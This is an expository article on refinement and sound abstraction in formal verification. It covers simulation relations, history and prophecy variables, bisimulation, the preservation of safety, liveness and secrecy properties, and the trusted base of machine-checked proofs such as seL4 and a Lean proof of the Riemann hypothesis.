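# Sound abstraction and refinement: proving that a simple model can stand in for a detailed one

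## Models, behaviours and the trusted base

A detailed mathematical model of a system refines a simpler one if the simple model allows every behaviour of the detailed one. The simple model is then called a sound abstraction of the detailed one, though it may also allow behaviours that the detailed one does not. People use refinement in formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving mathematically that a program or machine has some property. A direct proof about a detailed model is often too large for anyone to find. Instead, one can prove the property of the simple model and prove separately that the detailed model refines it. For a large class of properties, it follows that the detailed model has the property too. Engineers have built train-control software and operating-system kernels this way.

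In a pair of models, the simpler one is the abstract model and the more detailed one is the concrete model. The terms are relative, so a model in the middle of a chain is concrete compared with the one above it and abstract compared with the one below.

### A lift as a state machine

Most of these models are state machines. In *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Abadi and Lamport define a state machine as a triple: a set of states (possibly infinite), a subset of initial states, and a next-state relation, which is the set of pairs (s, t) such that the machine may go from s to t in one step. For example, if we record only whether a lift's door is open and whether its car is moving, the model has four states.

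| State | Door | Car | Possible steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (initial) | closed | still | open the door (to 2); start (to 3) |
| 2 | open | still | close the door (to 1) |
| 3 | closed | moving | stop (to 1) |
| 4 | open | moving | none, and no step leads here |

In state 1 the lift may do either of two things, and the model does not specify which. This is nondeterminism, which means that the model allows several next steps without assigning them probabilities. A designer leaves the choice open because it depends on facts outside the model (who pressed which button), or because a more detailed model will specify it later.

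A trace is the sequence of states, or of observable events, in one run of the model. One trace of the lift begins "closed and still, open and still, closed and still, closed and moving". Theorists prefer infinite traces, so they extend a run that ends by repeating its last state for ever. Proofs about a model depend only on the set of all its traces.

A property is then also a set of traces, the acceptable ones, and a model has the property if all its traces lie in that set. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) uses this definition to distinguish two kinds of property. A safety property rules out some bad event, such as the door standing open while the car moves. A finite run is enough to show a violation, because any trace σ outside the property P has a finite beginning with no continuation in P. A liveness property requires some good event, such as the car eventually coming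 when a passenger calls it. A finite run can't show a violation of this kind of property, since the car might still come however long the passenger has waited. Formally, every finite run α has a continuation β such that αβ lies in P.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, in "The door stays shut until the car arrives, and the car does arrive", the first clause is a safety property and the second is a liveness property.

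Safety and liveness need different proofs. Proving safety requires an invariant, a statement that holds in the initial states and that every step preserves. For the lift, "the door is closed or the car is still" is enough, and proving it means checking the initial state and each of the four steps in the table. Proving liveness requires a quantity that cannot keep falling for ever, such as the number of floors still to travel. Safety alone is easy to achieve, since a lift that never moves is always safe.

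### Why anyone wants a small model

Two on-off components gave four states. Each further component doubles the number, so 20 of them give 1,048,576 states and 40 give about 1.1 trillion. A single 32-bit counter has more than four billion values. This growth is called state explosion, and it makes most real programs too large for any method that visits their states one by one. The difficulty is also theoretical. Cousot explains in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* that no program can compute the set of all possible executions of an arbitrary program, so no fully automatic method can answer every question about that set.

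The other bottleneck is that somebody has to read the topmost model and decide whether it describes what they want. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, note that a specification is often smaller and simpler than the program, so developers can hope to check it by eye. But even a small specification can be hard to understand. In *BP*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) report that the programming-language researcher Benjamin Pierce took about a week to understand the main theorem about seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, well enough to lecture on it. Lower-level models are harder still to check. The same paper discusses a formal model of an ARM processor's instructions whose definitions fill around 7,000 lines and include consequential choices about undefined behaviour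 that are easy to miss.

### Which model refines which

*Refinement in State-Based Formalisms* (Lamport, 1996) uses the simple example of a digital clock that shows hours and minutes, with tape covering the minutes. Only an hour clock is visible, and its model has one kind of step, hr′ = (hr mod 12) + 1, where hr′ is the hour after the step. In the detailed model, each step advances the minutes, min′ = (min + 1) mod 60, and the hour changes only when min is 59.

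The detailed clock ought to refine the simple one, since taking off the tape changes nothing about the hours. On this first attempt it fails to. The simple model demands a new hour at every step, while 59 out of every 60 steps of the detailed clock leave the hour as it was. Lamport's repair is to let the simple model take steps that change nothing, known as stuttering steps. Now every trace of the detailed clock, with the minutes covered, is also a trace of the simple clock. Writing S_M for the hour-and-minute specification and S_H for the hour specification, Lamport can state the relation as a plain implication:

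S_M ⇒ S_H

The repair also allows a clock to stop forever at three o'clock, since a stopped clock takes only steps that change nothing. Lamport therefore adds to both models a condition that the clock keeps advancing, which is a liveness property. Abadi and Lamport show that the full set of traces of a state machine is always a safety property, so liveness must be specified separately from the machine.

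For a concrete model C and an abstract model A, then, C refines A when

Traces(C) ⊆ Traces(A)

once one has hidden the details of C that A does not mention. In the same way, Abadi and Lamport count one specification as implementing another if the second allows every externally visible behaviour of the first.

Every trace of the detailed model is also a trace of the simple model, because adding detail rules out behaviour. People often expect the reverse, since the detailed model has more variables and more states. The four-state lift has a trace in which the door opens and shuts for ever and the car never sets off. A more detailed lift, whose door can reopen at most twice before the car starts, has no such trace. The detailed lift refines the simple lift, and the simple lift soundly abstracts it.

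If Traces(C) ⊆ Traces(A), and every trace of A lies in P, then every trace of C lies in P, so the property carries over. The hard part is proving the first inclusion, since nobody can compare two infinite sets of infinite traces by inspection. The usual method is to pair up the states of the two models using a simulation relation and check one step at a time. Designers can also refine a model repeatedly, and properties already proved stay proved. *Foundations of the B Method* (Cansell and Méry, 2003) describes this process in the B method, a way of developing software together with its proofs. Developers start from a very abstract model and add detail through a sequence of more concrete ones, each refining the last.

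### Sound abstraction and ordinary simplification

Engineers simplify all the time, and most of their simplifications are not sound in this sense. Suppose that a real lift car coasts for half a second after the motor loses power. A modeller might leave this out and have the car stop at the instant of power-off. A lock that releases the door at power-off is then provably safe in the model, but in the real lift the door opens while the car is still moving. The proof may be correct, but it covers only the model's traces, which don't include the dangerous ones.

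A sound abstraction of the same lift can be just as crude, provided that it allows too many behaviours rather than too few. It might drop the half-second figure and let the car move for any number of steps after power-off, including zero. That covers the real car, along with unrealistic cases such as a car that coasts for an hour. A lock that waits for a sensor to read zero speed passes in this model, and the result holds for the real car because its half-second coast is one of the cases covered.

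A crude abstraction can still reject a safe design. For example, a timed lock that releases the door two seconds after power-off is safe with the real car, but it fails in the abstract model because some of the imaginary cars are still moving after two seconds. Cousot calls such a result a false alarm and argues that automatic methods can never eliminate false alarms entirely because, as noted above, the exact set of executions is not computable. A more precise abstraction can remove a particular false alarm, but it usually requires a bigger model and more computation.

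Cousot classifies testing as unsound because a test suite covers only some executions, and bounded model checking as unsound because it explores executions only up to a fixed length. This is right about proof but a little harsh on the methods. An error found by a test is real, whereas an alarm from an abstraction may be false, and a bounded check establishes whether a property holds for runs within its bound. But neither method justifies conclusions about the runs it leaves out. The same is true of an unsound simplification, which usually carries no warning that it is unsound.

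### What stays on trust

The trusted base of a proved guarantee is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved correct. Security engineers call it the "trusted computing base". "Trusted" means only that people rely on these things, whether or not they should.

Pure mathematics has the shortest list of things that must be trusted. On 20 November 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, although nobody could have read it in that time. Experts had already vetted the short formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's mathematical library,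 Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the proof was exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. People had to trust the statement and the checking software, but not the argument itself, which makes up nearly all of the text.

A guarantee about a real machine requires more trust than a guarantee about a model. The trusted base usually has four parts: the stated property, the lowest-level model, the proof checker, and the unproved code around the proved part.

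The stated property is hard to get right. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (Baumann, Beckert and colleagues, 2012) describes work on PikeOS, a small commercial kernel for embedded systems, and concludes that finding the right specification had become the bottleneck, ahead of proving it. One example is a system call that changes the priority of a thread (a running strand of a program) and returns the old priority. The manual describes the call in three sentences. It does not mention that the kernel can interrupt the call halfway, that another thread may change the priority in the meantime, and that the "old" value returned may then not be the one the caller expects. Someone who turns those sentences into a formula has to decide what they mean, and a proof about the formula will not show whether that decision was right.

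Evidence, not proof, connects the lowest-level model, which is the most detailed in the chain, to the physical system. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of row-hammer attacks, which violate the natural, usually unstated assumption that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. The theorem remains true of the model, but its guarantee may fail on the real computer. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists among the premises of the seL4 kernel's proof that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, and acknowledges that some bottom level of assumptions about the physical world will always remain.

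The proof checker is on the list because it is software too. Lean relies on a small component, its kernel (unrelated to an operating-system kernel), to decide whether a proof is valid. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike in bugs found in that kernel and in other checkers. The Lean community responded by writing more checkers independently, in the hope that no two share a mistake, and by developing checkers that come with a proof of their own correctness. For the Riemann proof, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that Lean's kernel had accepted all 175,187 modules, that two independently written checkers had accepted the full exported proof, and that the main theorems relied on only three standard axioms. One of those two checkers, Breitner's con-leche,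 comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. That proof is relative to set theory, so we still have to trust set theory, but that is about as reasonable an assumption as any. The seL4 Foundation, whose proof of its operating-system kernel relies mainly on a different proof assistant, advises readers to worry first about the assumptions on hardware and unproved code, and that still seems the right order now that Lean has several checkers.

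The unproved code in seL4 on ARM processors includes about 340 lines of assembly and, counted separately, about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. In the verified distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined, the unproved code includes a "shim layer" between the proved program and the operating system. Every network message and disk write passes through this layer.

None of these entries is permanent. seL4's list would normally include the compiler, which translates a program's source text into instructions for the processor. On some architectures the compiler no longer has to be trusted, because an automatic tool proves that the compiled kernel matches the C source. The guarantee then rests on a model of the processor's instructions.

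## Refinement and simulation relations

It is hard to prove directly that a concrete model C refines an abstract model A, that is, Traces(C) ⊆ Traces(A), because each model also has a hidden part. Suppose that C has the run

(e₀, z₀), (e₁, z₁), (e₂, z₂), …

in which each eᵢ is visible and each zᵢ is hidden. To show that A allows the same visible behaviour, one must find hidden states y₀, y₁, y₂, … that turn e₀, e₁, e₂, … into a run of A. As Abadi and Lamport point out, each yᵢ may depend on the entire run of C, including what happens after step i.

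A simulation relation replaces this search with a pairing of states fixed in advance. Whoever writes the proof chooses which states of A may be paired with each state of C, and then has to check only single steps.

### One check per step

Lynch and Vaandrager (1995), in *Forward and Backward Simulations*, define the main kinds of simulation for machines whose steps carry labels. A label names the event that an observer sees when the machine takes the step. A forward simulation from C to A is a relation R between their states that satisfies two conditions:

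1. R pairs every initial state of C with at least one initial state of A.
2. If R pairs c with a, and C has a step from c to c′ labelled e, then A has a step from a to some a′, also labelled e, and R pairs c′ with a′.

Trace inclusion follows by induction. Take any run of C through states c₀, c₁, c₂, … with labels e₁, e₂, …. By condition 1, A has an initial state a₀ that R pairs with c₀. Suppose we have built a run of A up to aₙ, with labels e₁ to eₙ, and R pairs cₙ with aₙ. By condition 2, A has a step labelled eₙ₊₁ from aₙ to a state aₙ₊₁ that R pairs with cₙ₊₁. Each stage extends the run built so far, so even an infinite run of C yields an infinite run of A with the same labels. Every trace of C is therefore a trace of A.

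For example, let C be a counter modulo 4, which runs 0, 1, 2, 3, 0 and so on, and let A be a toggle that alternates between even and odd. The counter starts at 0 and the toggle at even. The label of each step is the parity of the new value. The pairing is

R = {(0, even), (1, odd), (2, even), (3, odd)}

| Counter's step | Label | Toggle's matching step | Pair reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | odd | even → odd | (1, odd) |
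| 1 → 2 | even | odd → even | (2, even) |
| 2 → 3 | odd | even → odd | (3, odd) |
| 3 → 0 | even | odd → even | (0, even) |

R pairs the initial states, and the table covers every step of the counter, so the counter refines the toggle.

A counter modulo 3 does not refine the toggle. It steps from 2 to 0, both even, but the toggle has no step from even to even. When a check fails for one pairing of states, another pairing may still work, but none can here because "odd, even, even" is a trace of the counter and not of the toggle.

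R need not cover every state of C. If a program stores the modulo-4 counter in a byte, the values 4 to 255 never occur, and the pairing can omit them. Condition 2 then also requires that no step leads from a paired value to an omitted one, so the pairing includes an invariant. Lynch and Vaandrager observe that real simulation proofs almost always begin with a set of invariants, which help with the step checks. In the B method, developers write the pairing as a formula called the gluing invariant.

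The idea goes back to Robin Milner, who worked it out in a handwritten memo at Swansea in 1970. According to decomposition.al's *where simulation came from* (2025), which reproduces the memo, Milner had noticed that programmers often store data in an unnatural form for efficiency but still think in terms of the natural one. Milner's example program replaces every occurrence of a character in one text with a second text, so replacing "o" in "foo" with "bar" gives "fbarbar". This is easy to describe for strings, but the real program works on arrays of characters, and stating its correctness directly is fiddly. Milner instead related the real program, state by state, to "the ideal program that never got written". If the ideal program is correct and the relation holds, the real program is correct too.

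Milner (1971), in *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, compared proof by simulation with Robert Floyd's method of proving a program correct, which attaches statements to points in the program and checks that each step preserves them. Milner's wording can confuse modern readers because he says that the real program simulates the ideal one, while many later authors describe the same relation by saying that the abstract model simulates the concrete one.

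### Steps that nobody sees

The definition above requires one abstract step for each concrete step, which is often too strict. The hour clock could meet it only by taking stuttering steps while the minutes advanced. Lynch and Vaandrager label invisible steps τ and ignore τ when comparing traces. In their full definition, A may match a step of C with several steps or none, as long as the visible events agree.

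This changes the result for the counter modulo 3. Suppose the observer sees only a lamp, lit when the number is odd, and cannot tell when a step happens. The step from 2 to 0 leaves the lamp off, so it is now invisible, and the toggle matches it by staying in the same state. The relation that pairs 0 and 2 with even and 1 with odd is then a forward simulation. Whether this counter refines the toggle therefore depends on whether the observer can count steps, which the writer of the specification has to decide.

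The concrete model may also take fewer steps than the abstract one. Abadi and Lamport describe two clocks that show hours and minutes but hide the seconds. One advances one second per step and the other ten. An observer can't tell them apart, so each refines the other. To prove that the one-second clock refines the ten-second clock, we round its time down to a multiple of ten seconds, and nine steps out of ten become stuttering steps. In the other direction, no function from states to states works if each concrete step may match at most one abstract step, because the ten-second clock shows a new minute every six steps, while the one-second clock must take 59 hidden steps between one new minute and the next. Abadi and Lamport add a variable to the ten-second clock that slows it down. Lynch and Vaandrager's definition needs no such variable, because it lets one concrete step match ten abstract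 ones.

### Refinement mappings and history variables

In the simplest simulations every concrete state has exactly one partner, so the pairing is a function f from the states of C to the states of A. Abadi and Lamport call f a refinement mapping if it meets four conditions:

1. f leaves the visible part of each state unchanged.
2. f takes initial states to initial states.
3. f takes each step of C to a step of A or to no change.
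4. f takes each complete run that C allows to a run that meets A's liveness requirements.

The first three conditions concern one state or step at a time. The fourth concerns whole runs, although the usual method for proving liveness can often reduce it to checks on single steps.

A typical example is a queue. The abstract model holds a sequence of elements, the concrete one holds an array, and f reads the sequence off the array. Programmers call this data refinement, and the classic paper on it is Tony Hoare's from 1972. Hoare, He Jifeng and Jeff Sanders later defined a concrete data type as refining an abstract one if every program that uses the abstract type would work at least as well with the concrete one. This definition doesn't use traces, and Lynch and Vaandrager were surprised to find that the same two proof methods, forward and backward simulation, work for both definitions.

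Some refinements cannot be proved with a function. The toggle and the counter modulo 4 have the same traces, so the toggle also refines the counter. But no function from toggle states to counter states proves this, because "odd" would have to map to 1 at some times and 3 at others. The inverse of R is a forward simulation because a relation can pair "odd" with both 1 and 3.

The other remedy is to add a history variable to the toggle, which is a hidden variable that records something about the past without affecting what the machine can do. Here it counts steps modulo 4, and the refinement mapping reads the count. Lynch and Vaandrager proved that the two remedies are equivalent. A forward simulation from C to A exists exactly when adding some history variable to C makes a refinement mapping to A possible.

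### Bisimulation

Under the relation R, each step of the counter modulo 4 has a match in the toggle, and each step of the toggle has a match in the counter. A relation that matches steps in both directions is called a bisimulation. Pous and Sangiorgi (2019), in *Bisimulation and Coinduction Enhancements*, credit the notion to David Park, who in 1981 refined Milner's earlier ideas.

Bisimulation is stricter than having one simulation in each direction. Suppose one machine always does a and then b, while another either does the same or does a and stops. Each machine can simulate the other, but the two simulations pair their states differently. No bisimulation relates the machines, because the second can be stuck after a, when the first can always do b.

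Bisimulation is usually too strong for refinement. A designer who refines a model often removes behaviours on purpose, as with the lift whose door may reopen only twice, and a bisimulation would forbid that. Bisimulation is the right relation when two descriptions should be equivalent. Pous and Sangiorgi recount Milner's example of a semaphore, a device that limits how many processes can use a resource at once. A semaphore with two places should behave like two one-place semaphores side by side. The bisimulation has four pairs, two of which differ only in which of the small semaphores is occupied. Milner's technique of "bisimulation up to bisimilarity" lets the proof keep just one of those two. With n places, the full relation has 2ⁿ pairs and the reduced one needs only n + 1, so 20 places require 21 pairs instead of 1,048,576.

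*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) gives an industrial example of a pairing for real code. It presents a tool for Copilot, a language that NASA uses to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. A compiler translates each monitor into C, and the tool uses an automatic solver to try to prove that the code and the monitor correspond. One example monitor averages the last five temperatures. In Copilot the temperatures form an endless stream, while the C program keeps five of them in an array, with an index that marks the oldest. The pairing requires that at time n the i-th slot after the index holds item n + i of the stream, for i from 0 to 4. Each step overwrites the oldest slot with a new reading and advances the index by one, which restores the correspondence for time n + 1.

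The tool must also show that the C program crashes only where the monitor would, or that neither can crash. It exposed several compiler bugs on Copilot's own test examples. In one, the C code gave the sign of 0 as 1, but in Copilot it is 0.

### When the abstract model chooses too early

Forward simulation is sound but incomplete, so a refinement can hold even when no forward simulation exists. Let the abstract machine A have two steps labelled a from its initial state p. One leads to q₁, where only b can follow, and the other to q₂, where only c can follow. A's choice of a-step therefore determines whether b or c can follow. The concrete machine C has a single a-step, from s to t, and in t it can do either b or c. In both machines the complete traces are "a, b" and "a, c".

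A forward simulation from C to A would have to pair s with p. To match the a-step from s to t, it would also have to pair t with q₁ or q₂. But q₁ has no match for the c-step from t, and q₂ has none for the b-step. Pairing t with both does not help, since condition 2 applies to each pair separately.

Specifications like A are reasonable. Abadi and Lamport give the example of a system that displays ten arbitrary values one after another. In the specification, the system may pick all ten values before displaying them, while in the implementation it picks each value only when it is due, and no observer can tell the two apart.

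A backward simulation repairs this by checking steps from their end. It has three conditions:

1. R pairs every state of C with at least one state of A.
2. R pairs initial states of C only with initial states of A.
3. If C has a step from c to c′ labelled e, and R pairs c′ with a′, then A has a step labelled e to a′ from some state that R pairs with c.

In the example, all the conditions hold when we pair s with p, t with both q₁ and q₂, and the final states with each other. The b-step out of t has a match from q₁, the c-step has a match from q₂, and the a-step from p can reach either q₁ or q₂.

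To turn this into a proof about traces, we take a finite run of C, choose a partner for its last state, and work back to the beginning. An infinite run has no last state, so the method can fail. For example, suppose C is a clock that ticks for ever and A is a countdown that may start from any whole number and stops at zero. If we pair every state of C with every number, the conditions hold, because any number n is a possible start and a tick from n + 1 leads to it. A can match any finite run of ticks, but it can't tick for ever. Lynch and Vaandrager therefore require that each concrete state have only finitely many partners. Under that condition, Kőnig's lemma, a standard result about infinite trees, guarantees an infinite run of A that matches the infinite run of C.

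Abadi and Lamport achieve the same effect by adding a prophecy variable to C. A history variable records earlier steps, while a prophecy variable holds a prediction about later ones. It too must leave the visible behaviour unchanged. In the example, the prediction splits t into two states, (t, b) and (t, c). The a-step can lead to either, and only the predicted event can follow. A refinement mapping then takes (t, b) to q₁ and (t, c) to q₂. Each state may have only finitely many possible predictions, as the countdown illustrates. If we gave the everlasting clock a variable that predicted how many ticks remained, every run would have to end, which would change the visible behaviour.

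### When a proof must exist

With both kinds of variable available, Abadi and Lamport could prove a completeness theorem. Suppose that C refines A. Then one can add a history variable to C, and a prophecy variable to the result, so that a refinement mapping to A exists, provided that three conditions hold:

- C is machine closed, which means that its liveness requirements do not rule out any finite run that its state machine allows. If the machine lets a lift jam for good while the liveness requirement demands that it always arrive, the two together forbid jamming. That is a safety requirement, and step-by-step checks on the machine would miss it.
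- A has finite invisible nondeterminism. After any finite stretch of visible behaviour, there are only finitely many possibilities for what has happened inside A.
- A is internally continuous. If A forbids some complete run, one can tell either from the visible part of the run or from a finite piece of the whole.

Abadi and Lamport illustrate the third condition, which is the least intuitive, with a specification that counts upwards and has a hidden flag, fixed at the start, that is true if the count will eventually stop and false otherwise. An ordinary counter that may stop at any point, or never, has the same visible behaviour. Mapping this counter to the specification requires knowing from the start whether it will ever stop, and no prophecy variable with finitely many values per state can supply that information.

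The conditions are mild for safety properties. Abadi and Lamport show that every safety property has a specification that satisfies them, so a refinement mapping always exists if the specifications are written suitably. The theorem is less helpful for finding the mapping. In its proof, the history variable stores the entire run so far and the prophecy variable stores part of a matching run of A, which is inconvenient for real verification. The theorem also doesn't establish whether a given specification language can express these variables. *Eternity Variables to Prove Simulation of Specifications* later removes the first two conditions by replacing prophecy variables with a more powerful kind of auxiliary variable.

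Lynch and Vaandrager's classification shows which of these techniques a particular proof needs. The last column of the table gives conditions under which a refinement can always be proved by the method named in that row.

| Relation from C to A | Equivalent to | Always exists for a refinement if |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement mapping | – | each trace leads A to only one state, and only one run leads to each state of C |
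| Forward simulation | history variable, then refinement mapping | each trace leads A to only one state |
| Backward simulation with finitely many partners | prophecy variable, then refinement mapping | only one run leads to each state of C, and A has finite invisible nondeterminism |
| Forward simulation to an intermediate machine, then backward simulation to A | history variable, prophecy variable, then refinement mapping | A has finite invisible nondeterminism |

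The second row partly explains why forward simulation is used more often. Backward simulation is needed only if the same visible events can leave A in different states, as with q₁ and q₂. When Lynch and Vaandrager surveyed the field in 1995, people had used refinement mappings and forward simulations extensively, but backward simulations in only a few cases.

### Chains of models

Refinement is transitive. If C refines B and B refines A, then Traces(C) ⊆ Traces(B) ⊆ Traces(A), so C refines A. The pairings can also be combined, by pairing c with a whenever some state b of B is paired with both. Lynch and Vaandrager prove that combining two forward simulations gives a forward simulation, and that the same holds for refinement mappings and backward simulations. For example, a counter modulo 8 refines the counter modulo 4 if only parity is visible. This pairing takes 6 to 2 and the earlier one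 takes 2 to even, so the combined pairing takes 6 to even. It relates the counter modulo 8 to the toggle without a separate proof comparing the two directly.

Transitivity makes long developments feasible because each new model needs a proof only against the one above it, and each proof can deal with one design decision. However, Lynch and Vaandrager found one hybrid of backward and forward simulation that is not transitive, and in approximate simulation, where paired states may differ by a bounded amount, the errors can add up along a chain of models.

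### Computing the abstract model

In all these examples, both models were given and the task was to find a pairing. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, starts from the pairing and computes the abstract steps.

The pairing takes the form of two maps. The concretisation map γ takes each abstract value to the set of concrete states it stands for. The abstraction map α takes a set of concrete states to the most precise abstract value that covers them all. For the counter modulo 4, let the abstract values be "none", "even", "odd" and "any". Then γ(even) = {0, 2} and α({0, 2}) = even, while α({0, 1}) = any. The two maps must fit together, in the sense that

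α(X) ⊑ a if and only if X ⊆ γ(a)

where ⊑ means "is at least as precise as".

Now write post(X) for the set of states that C can reach in one step from a state in X. An abstract step function F is sound if, for every abstract value a,

post(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F(a))

In words, every step from a concrete state that a stands for leads to a state that F(a) stands for. If we pair c with a whenever c is in γ(a), this is condition 2 of forward simulation without the labels, with F(a) as a′. By the same induction as before, if γ(a₀) contains every initial state of C, then after n steps C must be in a state that Fⁿ(a₀) stands for.

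The most precise sound choice is F(a) = α(post(γ(a))). For the counter modulo 4, it gives F(even) = odd and F(odd) = even, which is the toggle. For the counter modulo 3, γ(even) is again {0, 2}, but post({0, 2}) = {0, 1}, so F(even) = any. The counter modulo 3 refines this weaker model, though it does not refine the toggle. The weaker model is less precise because F(any) = any, so the parity is unknown from the first step after "even" onward.

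## Which properties pass from the simple model to the detailed one

If a concrete model C refines an abstract model A, any property of single traces that holds for A also holds for C. For safety properties, this is true even if the models record only finite runs. If C violated a safety property, some finite run of C would show the violation, and A would violate the property too because it allows the same run. Liveness carries over only under further conditions, and secrecy often does not carry over at all.

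### Liveness and the machine that does nothing

Many definitions of refinement compare only finite runs. Mantel (2001) uses such a definition in *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement* and points out that it does not consider liveness. Under this definition, a machine that does nothing refines every model, because its only run is the empty one and every model allows the empty run as the beginning of a longer one. For example, a lift that never moves would refine a lift that answers every call.

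If traces are complete runs, a designer can exclude the dead lift by adding a fairness requirement to the abstract model. Fairness means, roughly, that a step which stays possible forever must eventually happen. A run in which the car stands still forever while it could start is then no longer a trace of A, so a concrete model that allows such a run does not refine A. Liveness passes to the concrete model by the same inclusion argument as safety. The inclusion takes more work to prove, which is why Abadi and Lamport's refinement mappings have a fourth condition about whole runs.

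CSP, Tony Hoare's notation for communicating processes, instead records what a machine can refuse to do. A failure is a pair (s, X), meaning that after the trace s the machine may refuse every event in the set X. A divergence is a trace after which the machine may work internally for ever without responding. C refines A in this sense if

failures(C) ⊆ failures(A) and divergences(C) ⊆ divergences(A)

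The inclusion fails because the dead lift can initially refuse both "open" and "start", which a working lift can't do. This relation guarantees that C responds wherever A must respond, but the car may still never set off if somebody keeps opening the door, and ruling that out requires fairness.

Bisimulation is stricter again because it matches steps in both directions, so neither machine can stop where the other must continue. Unlike trace inclusion, it also preserves statements about what is possible, such as "the passenger can always get the door open". A refinement that only satisfies trace inclusion may remove the runs in which the door opens. Versions of bisimulation that ignore invisible steps need an extra condition to exclude a machine that takes such steps for ever.

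### The refinement paradox

Suppose that a program holds a secret bit h and prints one bit, and that its specification allows either output whatever h is. If we write each run as a pair (h, output), the specification is

A = {(0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1)}

An observer who sees the output learns nothing, because both values of h remain possible. Now let the implementation always print h:

C = {(0, 0), (1, 1)}

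Under trace inclusion, C is a legal refinement of A because C's traces are a subset of A's, even though C prints the secret. A program that always prints 0 is also a legal refinement, and it leaks nothing.

This is the refinement paradox, which Mantel traces to work by Jeremy Jacob in 1989. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer had defined noninterference in 1982 as the requirement that what users with access to secrets do has no effect on what other users see. Several researchers then extended the definition to systems with open choices. John McLean showed in 1994 that many of these extensions share a form: for any two runs of a system, the system must also have a third run that mixes them. In generalised noninterference, the third run has the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other. In the example, the runs (0, 0) and (1, 1) require the run (0, 1), which A contains and C lacks.

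Clarkson and Schneider (2009) generalized this in *Hyperproperties*. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, where each set of traces is a system that the policy permits. They proved that refinement preserves exactly the hyperproperties that are subset-closed, meaning that if a set of traces satisfies the hyperproperty, so does every subset of it. If H is subset-closed and the simple model A satisfies it, then the detailed model C ⊆ A satisfies it too. If H is not subset-closed, some system that satisfies H has a subset that violates it, and that subset is an insecure refinement of the system.

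| Requirement | Subset-closed? | Effect of removing traces |
|---|---|---|
| The door never opens while the car moves | yes | the remaining runs were already acceptable |
| Every call is eventually answered (complete runs) | yes | the same |
| Runs that start alike for a public observer go on looking alike | yes | a violation takes two runs, and removal adds none |
| The mean response time over all runs is at most one second | no | losing the fast runs raises the mean |
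| Some run terminates | no | that run may be the one removed |
| Generalised noninterference | no | the required third run may disappear |

The third row is a secrecy policy, observational determinism, so refinement can preserve some secrecy policies. Two finite runs are enough to show a violation of this policy, so one can also verify it by running two copies of the system side by side and proving an ordinary safety property of the pair. Clarkson and Schneider proved that the same reduction works with k copies whenever k finite runs are enough to show any violation.

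### Leaks with a certificate

Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, show how a malicious developer using the B method could exploit the same freedom as in the one-bit example to leak a password. They specify a login manager with an operation that may list the existing accounts in any order. The developer implements it to compare the administrator's password with a guess and return the list in ascending order if the password is smaller, and in descending order otherwise. This is a valid refinement. By changing the guess between calls, the developer can halve the possibilities each time, so about 20 calls are enough to find one password among a million. An honest programmer can leak data by accident in much the same way, for instance by returning a record whose unused bytes still hold old data from memory.

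Specifying the order of the list would close this channel. Jaeger and Hardin consider it impractical to do so for every output, and B provides no way to state that a specification leaves no choices to the implementation. They also try requiring the list to be a function of the set of accounts alone. The order then can't depend on the password, but the operation's running time still can, because B's refinement relation doesn't take time into account.

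Jaeger and Hardin suggest that "paradox" may be too strong a word, because refinement concerns what a program outputs, while confidentiality concerns how it arrives at the output. This explanation fits the timing leak well, but it fits the printed bit less well, because the sets of possible outputs are enough to reveal that leak.

### Making secrecy survive

One solution is to remove the open choices before proving secrecy. Bill Roscoe and others did this in CSP in the 1990s by requiring the system to look deterministic to the public observer. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, did the same for seL4. Their definition implies that if one action can lead from a state to two different states, no security domain (roughly, a group of programs with the same access) can tell the two apart. They proved that every refinement preserves this form of noninterference.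 The team could therefore reason about the abstract specification, which in their experience took a tenth of the effort of reasoning about the code. *A Verified Information-Flow Architecture* (2015) relies on a similarly strong definition, which is easy to satisfy there because its abstract machine is deterministic.

However, the definition rejects some secure specifications, including the one that prints an arbitrary bit. If the designer wants the bit to be random, the specification can assign it a probability. *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012) treats secrecy as a guessing game in which the program's public output counts as a guess at the secret. If the specification sets the output by a fair coin, the guess is wrong with probability one half. Refinement may raise the guaranteed probability of a good outcome but never lower it, so it rules out a program that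 copies the secret to the output.

Another reply is to change the refinement relation. Mantel gives an example of an insecure refinement that looks harmless. A system has two public events and one secret event, which can each happen at most once, in any order. The designer decides that the second public event must wait until either the first public event or the secret one has happened. Anyone who then sees the second public event before the first knows that the secret event has occurred. Mantel's refinement operators repair such a decision automatically, either by disabling more steps or by keeping some steps enabled that the designer wanted to disable. In this example, it would be safe to make the second public event always wait for the first.

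In *How to brew-up a refinement ordering*, Morgan (2009) attaches to each outcome a "shadow", the set of values that the hidden variable h could still have as far as an attacker can tell. Each outcome of the implementation, with shadow H_I, must match an outcome of the specification that has the same variable values and a shadow H_S ⊆ H_I. The attacker therefore learns no more than the specification allows. If the specification picks h from {0, 1} in one hidden step, both outcomes have the shadow {0, 1}. An implementation that sets h to 0 has the shadow {0}, so it fails this test, although it passes ordinary refinement.

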